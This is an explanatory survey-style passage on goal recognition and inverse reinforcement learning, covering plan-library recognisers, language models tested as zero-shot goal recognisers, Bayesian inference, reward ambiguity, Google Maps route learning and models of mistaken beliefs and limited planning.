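Zhang, Ip and colleagues combined the hierarchy of a plan library with the flexibility of a planner. They divide a kitchen task such as making soup into smaller tasks, and divide those into actions with requirements and effects. They assume that a cook usually chooses an efficient way of dividing up the task, then picks at random from the actions that are possible next. To save time, their program calculates probabilities for at most five meals. After the first 20% of the cook's actions, its top choice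 was right 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for an earlier hierarchical recogniser that gives a single answer without probabilities. After 80% of the actions, the earlier recogniser was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the new program.

Actions unrelated to the goal can cause errors in a hierarchical recogniser. When the researchers changed a recipe for spaghetti carbonara to include adding milk to a second pot, the earlier recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the extra step was adding spaghetti to a third pot instead, the recogniser found no explanation. In the new model, an unrelated action makes a goal less likely without ruling it out, but the researchers could show this only in theory because they had no planner that could handle such actions.

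Learned recognisers use examples of behaviour instead of a hand-written model of how people act. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated pedestrians, each heading for one of 24 places. The network uses a pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate which places they like and which they believe are open, then combines these estimates with the current path to predict the destination. Halfway along the path, its top choice was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for Bayesian inverse planning. With the whole path, it was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for inverse planning. Inverse planning did so well on whole paths partly because its formula was based on the assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as the simulated pedestrians did.

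A neural network can also do the planner's part of the calculation. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, where the observer has to work out which agents are on the same team as well as what each team wants to build from blocks. Their network estimates how probable each observed action would be for an agent with a given team and goal. There are 7,154,784 combinations of teams and goals, but one team's score doesn't depend on the other teams' goals. For each way of dividing the agents into teams, the program can therefore add up the best score each team could have, and discard that division if the total is too low to reach the top ten. It found the same final top ten as a full search but ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster, because it still had to score many pairs of teams and goals.

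### Test problems that come from one planner

The kitchen and pedestrian results both depended on how the researchers generated the behaviour. The simulated cooks followed optimal plans, which Zhang, Ip and colleagues say favoured the earlier recogniser. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the field's standard test problems have a similar bias. To make such a problem, researchers choose a goal, run a planner to get a plan, and delete some of the actions. The planners are all similar, and the problems don't test whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans.

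Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal. In one example, the possible goals were to spell "raw", "draw", "row" or "ear" with blocks, and the true goal was "draw". With half the actions deleted, the landmark method identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

They then measured precision, the share of the returned goals that were correct, across the whole set of problems. If the method had to succeed on at least one of the five plans for a goal, precision was 57% with 10% of the actions visible and 90% with half of them visible. If it had to succeed on all five, precision fell to 13% and 54%. With every action visible, the stricter requirement lowered precision only from 95% to 93%.

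Evidently, whether the method recognises a goal often depends on how the person pursues it. It is less clear how much the old problems exaggerated the method's performance. The researchers also report accuracy, which is much higher than precision because it gives credit for rejecting wrong goals. With 10% of the actions visible, accuracy was 85% on the old problems. On the new ones, it was 76% under the strict requirement but 89% under the lenient one, so the apparent decline comes from the stricter requirement at least as much as from the new plans.

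### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models learn from text about cooking, deliveries and much else, so they might recognise goals without a planner or special training. In May 2026, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using four standard sets of problems. Blocks World involves stacking blocks, and Driverlog involves drivers and trucks delivering packages. Campus has short plans and only two possible goals, while Dock-Worker Robots has plans of about 50 actions.

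Each model received a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. It had to score every goal, return the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. The researchers showed it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions, using 429 problems at each level up to 70% and 163 at 100%. They compared the models with the landmark method.

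An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those returned, so a model could improve its accuracy by returning more goals. The first table gives accuracy across all four sets, and the average number of goals returned at the lowest and highest levels.

| Recogniser | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals returned (10%) | Goals returned (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
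| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.5% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, was the best of the language models. At 10% observation it was well ahead of the landmark method, but only because it returned nearly five goals at a time, and its precision was 28%, compared with 39% for the landmark method. At full observation its precision was 94%, slightly higher than the landmark method's 89%.

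GPT-5.4's accuracy fell between the first two levels, as the number of goals it returned dropped from 4.6 to 2.0 before it had enough evidence to narrow them down. GPT-4o was about as accurate with 10% of the actions as with all of them. Qwen 3.5, a small model from Alibaba, often returned nothing.

The second table shows how accuracy changed from the 10% level to the 100% level in each set.

| Set (average number of candidate goals) | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
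|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World (20.3) | 44% → 100% | 63% → 99% | 53% → 77% | 43% → 41% | 0% → 23% |
| Campus (2) | 87% → 100% | 93% → 87% | 93% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 80% → 0% |
| Driverlog (7.1) | 45% → 100% | 65% → 100% | 44% → 96% | 45% → 46% | 0% → 0% |
| Dock-Worker Robots (7.3) | 38% → 93% | 74% → 93% | 25% → 54% | 36% → 25% | 0% → 68% |

GPT-4o's perfect accuracy on Campus is less impressive than it looks because, at the 10% level, it returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals.

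The models' explanations show some of what went wrong. GPT-4o would mention a relevant block but then give scores that didn't reflect it. GPT-5.4 once got the final stack of ten blocks wrong, even though it had every action. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a halfway stage for the finished stack. The instructions may have contributed to such errors, because they didn't state that some actions might be missing. Qwen 3.5 sometimes noticed that a sequence was impossible as it stood and refused to continue.

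GPT-OSS did much better than GPT-5.4, which is surprising because GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when the researchers ran the experiments. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS reasoned more before it answered. It produced an average of 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. Producing more text was not enough by itself, since Qwen 3.5 produced even more. Still, GPT-5.4 might have done better with more room to reason, and the results are weak evidence about newer models.

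### Combining language models with Bayesian inference

The landmark method needs a list of goals and a formal description of every action. A language model can work from ordinary text and suggest possible goals itself, but it may not weigh the evidence consistently. Several systems therefore use a language model to set up the problem and Bayes' rule to combine the evidence. In NIPE, the game-show system in the previous section, the language model only translated the text.

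Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave the language model more to do. Their system answers questions about what someone in a story wants or believes. The language model decides which mental states are relevant, suggests a few possibilities for each, and estimates the individual probabilities, such as how likely a person with a certain goal and belief would be to act in a certain way. The system then multiplies and adds these probabilities according to Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. It chooses between models of the person by their utility:

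$$U=-H-\alpha n$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), $n$ is the number of mental states in the model, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for extra complexity.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The system has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, and gives a 50% probability that she believes they are fresh. The system then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so Kavya's action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

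Across five collections of such questions, AutoToM was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model inside it, on its own. The advantage was largest on a collection with long descriptions (75.5% against 44.0%) and small on one with short, everyday stories (86.9% against 82.4%). When the researchers chose the relevant mental states by hand, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 82.7%. The utility formula rewards certainty rather than correctness, so the system can settle on a confident wrong answer if the language model's estimates are wrong.

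*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a robot that helps someone cook. The person might ask for "a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats and fruit, which would suit either oatmeal or a parfait. A language model proposes dishes and scores how well each one fits the request and the actions. The system uses Bayes' rule only to choose a helpful question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

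The researchers ran 967 simulations in which the person was making one of 30 recipes, and did not tell the robot what the recipes were. They compared their system, BALI, with GOOD, an earlier system that makes fuller use of Bayes' rule but ignores the person's actions. GOOD has a language model play a person with each possible goal, and uses the results to judge how well each goal explains what the person said.

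| System | First choice correct | True goal in top three | Robot's mistakes per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI, with questions | 75.2–78.9% | 98.8–98.9% | 3.1–4.1 |

The range in the last row comes from using a smaller or a larger language model. Without questions, BALI's first choice was hardly better than GOOD's, although the robot made far fewer mistakes. Most of the improvement in the first choice came from asking roughly two questions per meal. The comparison doesn't show whether Bayes' rule is better than a language model's scores, because GOOD had less information. The simulated cooks also never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the researchers tried the system with only three real people.

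In another version of the experiment, the robot had a very large plan library, with 30 recipes and 10,000 example action sequences for each. With questions, its first choice was right 95.0% of the time, and it made no mistakes.

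## Learning a reward function when the goals cannot be listed

A woman cycles to work each morning. Her goal is obvious, but it doesn't explain why she goes round the hill instead of over it. Her route depends on how she weighs time against effort, and perhaps against traffic or the state of the road. An observer can't list every possible weighting as a separate goal, because there are infinitely many. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates a reward function that explains her choices.

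The reward function is often a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Each $\phi$ is something the observer can measure, such as minutes of travel or the presence of a hill, and each $w$ is how much the person cares about it. The observer chooses the features and estimates the weights. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of features. If the cyclist is avoiding a dog that lives at the top of the hill, an observer who has not included dogs as a feature will conclude that she dislikes climbing.

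### How many minutes a hill is worth

On some mornings, the cyclist chooses between a flat route that takes 13 minutes and a hilly one that takes 10. She takes the flat route 80% of the time. On other mornings, she chooses between two flat routes that take 10 and 12 minutes, and she takes the shorter one 73% of the time.

Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals β times the difference in their rewards. Let $c$ be the cost of a minute and $h$ the cost of the hill, and set β to 1. The two flat routes give the cost of a minute, and the other pair then gives the cost of the hill:

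$$2c=\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 0.99,\quad\text{so } c\approx 0.5$$

$$h-3c=\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 1.39,\quad\text{so } h\approx 2.9$$

The cyclist therefore dislikes the hill as much as 5.8 extra minutes of travel. A different β would change the weights on time and on the hill by the same factor, so their absolute sizes are arbitrary, but the hill would still be equivalent to nearly six minutes. The observer can also predict choices that the cyclist has never faced. If the flat route took 15 minutes and the hilly one still took 10, the observer would expect her to take the flat one about 60% of the time.

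The estimate is less precise than it looks. If the percentages came from 100 mornings of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the hill would run from about 4.2 to 7.4 minutes.

### When the person always chooses the best action

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) made the stricter assumption that the person always takes the best action. Suppose a second cyclist always takes the flat 13-minute route over the hilly one, and the shorter of the two flat routes. The observer learns only that $h\ge 3c$ and $c\ge 0$. Avoiding the hill might be worth three minutes to her, or thirty. The first cyclist's preferences were easier to measure because she sometimes went over the hill.

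For longer sequences of actions, Ng and Russell derived a general condition. Label the actions so that the person's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward in each state. The person's behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the person carries on as observed. Multiplying it by $P_{a_1}-P_a$ gives the difference in this expected reward between the states the chosen action $a_1$ leads to and those the alternative $a$ leads to. The condition requires that this difference is never negative for any alternative.

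A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every action is optimal when none earns a reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes how Ng and Russell dealt with this problem. They looked for the reward that makes the chosen action beat the next-best one by the largest total margin, while limiting the size of the rewards and penalizing large ones. Linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find this reward quickly.

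A large margin isn't necessarily evidence of a correct reward, though. For the second cyclist, the two margins are $h-3c$ and $2c$, which sum to $h-c$. If both costs must lie between 0 and 1, the total is largest when $h=1$ and $c=0$. These values would imply that she hates hills and doesn't care about time, even though she takes the shorter flat route every day. The method allows this reward because her choice is still optimal when the flat routes tie.

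### Guessing, solving, comparing and adjusting

Arora and Doshi show that many IRL methods follow the same loop. The program starts with a guess at the reward function, solves the planning problem to predict how someone with that reward would behave, compares this with the person's actual behaviour, and adjusts the reward. It repeats the last three steps until the predicted and actual behaviour are close enough.

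In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which they applied to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. Many policies can produce the same average number of minutes and hills. Their method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because it assumes the least beyond those averages. The later version for uncertain environments solves:

$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mu$$

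Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the person's choices, and $\mu$ is the person's own discounted feature totals, averaged over the observed trips. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the solution makes the probability of a route proportional to $e^{r(\text{route})}$, the exponential of its total reward. The program adjusts the weights by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the mismatch:

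$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\Big(\mu-E_{\pi_w}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

Suppose the program first estimates the first cyclist's penalties as 0.5 per minute, which is right, and 1 for the hill, which is too low. It predicts that she will take the hilly route 62% of the time and average 11.1 minutes when she has that choice. She actually takes it 20% of the time and averages 12.4 minutes. The program raises the hill penalty. It also lowers the penalty per minute, because her trips are longer than it predicted. Later rounds raise the penalty per minute again as the hill penalty rises, and the estimates settle at 0.5 and 2.9.

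A year earlier, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir had proposed Bayesian IRL, which gives a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one:

$$P(r\mid D)\propto P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_r(s,a')}}$$

$D$ is the observed behaviour, and $Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and then acting perfectly. Suppose the observer knows that each minute of travel lowers the reward by 0.5, and thinks the hill is equally likely to lower it by 1, 3 or 5, equivalent to 2, 6 or 10 minutes of travel. The cyclist takes the flat 13-minute route on four mornings out of five. The posterior probability is then 68% that the hill is as bad as 6 minutes of travel and 22% that it is as bad as 10, with the rest on 2. Real problems have too many possible rewards to list, so the program takes a random walk through them that spends more time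 on the more probable ones.

The two methods can disagree even when they use the same reward. Suppose three routes to work are equally good. One starts with a left turn, and the other two start with a right turn and split later. Bayesian IRL makes left and right equally likely, so it gives the left-hand route a probability of 50% and each of the others 25%. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. Rawat and Rust treat the Bayesian result as a bias towards paths with fewer branches. But if the two right-hand routes differ only in which side of a small park they pass, counting them as separate options seems to exaggerate how often people would turn right.

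### The same equations in economics

Economists reached the same model earlier, in Rust's 1987 study of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. Rust assumed the manager always chose the best action, given a reward of $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the part of the reward that only the decision-maker sees, such as a headwind on the cyclist's flat route. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice.

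If the hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the probability that an action comes out best is exactly the softmax rule. The values then satisfy a "soft" version of Bellman's equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

The only change from the ordinary equation is that $V$ uses the logarithm of a sum instead of the maximum. This makes $V$ always a little higher than the value of the best single option, because having alternatives is useful. For the first cyclist, having the hill as well as the flat route adds 0.22 units, or about 27 seconds per trip, because the hill is the better choice on one morning in five.

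Maximum-entropy IRL derives these equations by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, as though people enjoyed being unpredictable, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why they would. The equations are the same either way, and an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether the cyclist had a good reason to climb the hill that day or made a mistake.

Rust's method of estimation also resembles the IRL loop, with an outer search over rewards and an inner step that solves the planning problem. The inner step is slow. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut, which uses the fact that the observed frequencies already reveal differences in value:

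$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the researcher only has to solve a few sets of linear equations once, instead of solving a planning problem for every guess at the reward.

Denmark's car tax shows how economists use the estimated rewards. The country has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and has changed it so little that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. In 2022, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

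### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Such predictions depend on the right reward function, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the woman in the kitchen can boil the kettle and then either make tea or walk away. The kettle always works, and her discount factor is 0.9. The table shows two sets of rewards she might have.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | −1 | 3.5 |
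| Make tea with the boiled water | 10 | 5 |
| Walk away from the boiled water | 0 | −5 |
| **Total for boiling, then making tea** | 8 | 8 |
| **Total for boiling, then walking away** | −1 | −1 |

In the first set of rewards, she finds boiling the kettle a chore and loves tea. In the second, she enjoys boiling the kettle, likes tea half as much and hates to waste hot water. Every plan has the same total reward in both sets, so she would behave the same way.

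Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the kitchen, the potential is 5 when the water has boiled and 0 otherwise. This is called reward shaping, and over a whole plan it adds:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

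Each state's potential appears once when the person arrives and once when they leave, and the two cancel, so only the starting state's potential remains. All the plans start there, so their totals change by the same amount and the best plan stays the best. Softmax choices don't change either, because they depend only on differences between totals.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is safe in every environment. For example, a robot that earns a point for each step towards the fridge, and loses none for stepping away, can collect points for ever by pacing back and forth. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

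For softmax choices, this ambiguity has an exact form. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a given policy, which for a long-running problem with β = 1 becomes:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$V$ can be any function of the state. If it is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, this reward always fits the behaviour perfectly, but it only restates what the person does.

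The ambiguity is greater if the person always takes the best action. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the actions the person never takes could then also be worse by any amount.

The observer reached a single answer from the first cyclist's choices only by assuming that she cares about just travel time and hills. If every street corner could have its own reward, many different sets of rewards would fit her choices.

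### When the ambiguity matters

If the environment stays the same, the observer can often ignore the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all rewards that fit a softmax policy give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor don't change. An observer who wants only to reproduce skilled behaviour may not need the true reward either. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a method that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward.

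But if the kettle breaks, pressing the switch no longer boils the water. Under the first set of rewards, pressing it would then bring a reward of −1 and no benefit, so the woman would stop. An assistant that had learned the second set would earn 3.5 from every press, so it would keep pressing forever. The potential of boiled water has become part of the reward for pressing the switch, because in the original kitchen pressing it always led to boiled water.

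Justin Fu and colleagues showed a similar failure in 2018 with a simulated four-legged "ant". They trained it to walk and then disabled two of its legs. A reward from an imitation method was useless to the ant in its new body. Their own method, adversarial IRL, trains one neural network for the reward and another for the potential, and keeps only the reward network. With that reward, the ant learned to crawl. Their proof that the method correctly separates the reward from the potential applies only when the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. People often care about the action too, for example when they dislike cycling uphill.

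The ambiguity also matters to an observer who wants to know why someone does something. No amount of watching the woman use a working kettle would show whether she enjoys boiling it.

### Ways to narrow down the reward

Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. In the kitchen, a reward of zero for walking away rules out the second set and leaves the first. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used this approach to study people who read fiction in instalments. They assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones.

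The assumption can be wrong without any sign of it in the data. If the woman hates wasting hot water, setting that reward to zero gives the wrong rewards for boiling the kettle and for tea, but the model still predicts her behaviour perfectly until the kettle breaks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the observer use a known average reward instead. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average.

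Watching the same person in a different environment provides new evidence. If the woman keeps pressing the switch of a kettle she knows is broken, she probably enjoys pressing it. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ in the right ways. Rawat and Rust note that when data is limited, environments that are too similar can still leave large errors.

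When many rewards fit the behaviour, other methods choose one by a general rule. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* prefers rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) chooses the centre of the set of rewards that fit. Neither rule gives much reason to think that the chosen reward is the person's own.

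Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ L(r,x)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Suppose an app must recommend either a flat route of 15 minutes or a hilly one of 10 to the second cyclist, who never takes the hill. The app estimates that avoiding the hill is worth between 3 and 12 minutes to her. The flat route takes 5 minutes longer, so if avoiding the hill is worth only 3 minutes, recommending the flat route loses her 2. If avoiding the hill is worth 12 minutes, recommending the hilly route loses her 7. The app should recommend the flat route because its worst-case loss is smaller.

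The remaining loss of 2 minutes measures how far the observations fall short of the information the app needs. If the loss were too large, the app would need more information about the cyclist before recommending anything. An app that arbitrarily picked one of the rewards that fit the observations might choose 3 minutes and send her over the hill, without indicating how much worse off that could leave her.

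### Learning route preferences in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to the world's road network. Their model had about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and they trained it on 110 million trips. The system learns one reward for each stretch of road and treats the destination as the place where the trip ends, because a separate policy for every destination would have been far too large to store. It calculates the rewards in advance, and an ordinary route-finding program then looks for the path with the highest total reward.

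The largest version had 360 million parameters and took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines. The researchers counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. Compared with a system that used travel time and hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, the number of correct routes rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For driving, that meant worldwide accuracy rose from about 43% to 50%.

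Their method also addresses the disagreement between Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL. It considers all possible paths for a set number of steps, then assumes that the traveller takes the best path from there. With one step it is the same as Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited steps it is the same as maximum-entropy IRL. With ten steps it produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people, too, may compare nearby options in detail and only estimate what comes later. The evidence is slight, because the gain over the next-best IRL method was only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The researchers also counted results as statistically significant at p-values up to 0.122, a lenient threshold.

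The choice of reward function mattered much more. The table gives the share of correct driving routes in nine test cities.

| Reward function | Correct routes |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL, separate value for each stretch of road | 49.3% |
| IRL, neural network and separate values | 50.3% |

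Most of the improvement came from giving each stretch of road its own value, but these values can reflect errors in the map as well as drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a route as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers used the route anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. This reward improved the directions by making up for the map's error, and didn't mean that drivers had any special liking for the gate.

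Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards don't reflect travellers' true preferences. The travellers were also using Google's navigation during the trips, so some may have taken a route because the app suggested it.

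## Separating what people want from how they err

A woman walks up to her locked garden door without the key. She may only want to look through the glass, or she may want to go out and not know the door is locked. The methods described so far mostly assume that the person knows the situation and plans well, apart from random slips. On that assumption, her walking to the door without the key is evidence against her wanting to go out.

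### Wrong beliefs

An observer can instead treat her belief as a second unknown and give a probability to each combination of goal and belief. In the table, the observer starts 60% sure that she wants to go out and has no idea whether she thinks the door is locked. If she wanted to go out and thought the door was locked, she would nearly always fetch the key first.

| What she wants | What she thinks | Prior | P(walks to the door without the key) | Posterior |
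|---|---|---|---|---|
| To go out | Door is unlocked | 0.3 | 0.9 | 42% |
| To go out | Door is locked | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2% |
| To look out | Door is unlocked | 0.2 | 0.9 | 28% |
| To look out | Door is locked | 0.2 | 0.9 | 28% |

Adding the first two rows gives a 44% probability that she wants to go out. An observer who assumed she knew about the lock would put it at 8%. The probability that she tries the handle is 0.95 if she wants to go out and thinks the door is unlocked, 0.2 if she wants to go out and thinks it is locked, and 0.02 if she only wants to look. If she does try it, the observer who allows for a mistaken belief becomes 97% sure that she wants to go out, while the observer who assumes she knew about the lock becomes only 45% sure.

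Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of inference in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their experiments, a student looks for lunch on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The natural conclusion is that the student likes Mexican food best and hoped the Mexican truck was in the far space, although it never appears.

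If $r$ is the student's reward for each kind of food and $b_1$ is the student's belief at the start, the observer calculates:

$$P(r,b_1\mid a_{1:T})\propto P(r)\,P(b_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid b_t,r)$$

The belief $b_t$ changes as the student sees more. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only under the early belief, and turning back makes sense only under the later one.

Beliefs and desires can still compensate for each other. Suppose the detour takes the student 2 units of effort. It is worth making if the probability of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much better it is than the Korean one, is more than 2. A student who likes Mexican food 4 units more must think the truck is more than 50% likely to be there. One who likes it 10 units more needs a probability of just over 20%. The same walk could therefore result from a mild preference and high confidence that the truck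 is there, or from a strong preference and low confidence.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

People also go wrong when they know the facts, because planning is hard. The softmax rule treats each wrong step as a separate slip, which can make the result of a single misjudgement look almost impossible. Suppose someone takes six steps the wrong way before turning back, and each one makes the journey two steps longer. With β = 1, the rule gives these six steps a probability of about three in a million. But if one person in ten misreads the map at the start, about one in ten will take all six steps.

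Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the errors into the planning. Their simulated person considers possible future states one at a time, and gives up after a number of them that varies at random. The next state to consider is more likely to be a promising one:

$$P(s)\propto e^{-[c(s)+h(s,g)]/\tau}$$

Here $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching state $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\tau$ sets how random the search is. When the search stops, the person heads for the last state considered, and plans again on arrival or when something unexpected happens.

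The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, starts with a set of simulated people, ten for each goal in the main tests. Each plans only as far ahead as the next observation requires. After every observation, the algorithm gives more weight to the simulated people whose plans predicted it. When a few have most of the weight, it copies them and drops the others. The probability of a goal is the total weight of those with that goal.

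In one test, a player collects keys to reach one of three gems. The player uses the first key on a door that brings the blue gem closer, but doesn't notice that reaching it takes two more keys. The player gets stuck, and the algorithm still correctly infers that the player wanted the blue gem. Recognisers that discard unreachable goals would rule out the blue gem.

The researchers compared their algorithm with Bayesian IRL, which assumes softmax choices. They gave Bayesian IRL an unrealistic advantage by providing the observed paths in advance, so that it could concentrate its calculations on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

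| Problem (number of goals) | Inverse plan search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Bayesian IRL did badly on the larger problems mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. In the gem maze, it took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.9 for inverse plan search. When it was given the paths in advance, it was more accurate than inverse plan search on all four problems, even though the flawed paths came from the same model of planning that inverse plan search assumes. The table is therefore good evidence that inverse plan search is faster, but little evidence that it models human error better.

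Comparing the two methods with people gives better evidence for that account, although only eight people took part. Across ten paths in the gem maze, the algorithm's answers correlated at 0.89 with people's, against 0.51 for Bayesian IRL given the paths in advance. When a player turned back for a second key, people's and the algorithm's inferences about the goal changed. Those of Bayesian IRL changed more slowly, because it assumes softmax choice, which makes a player quite likely to undo a step for no reason.

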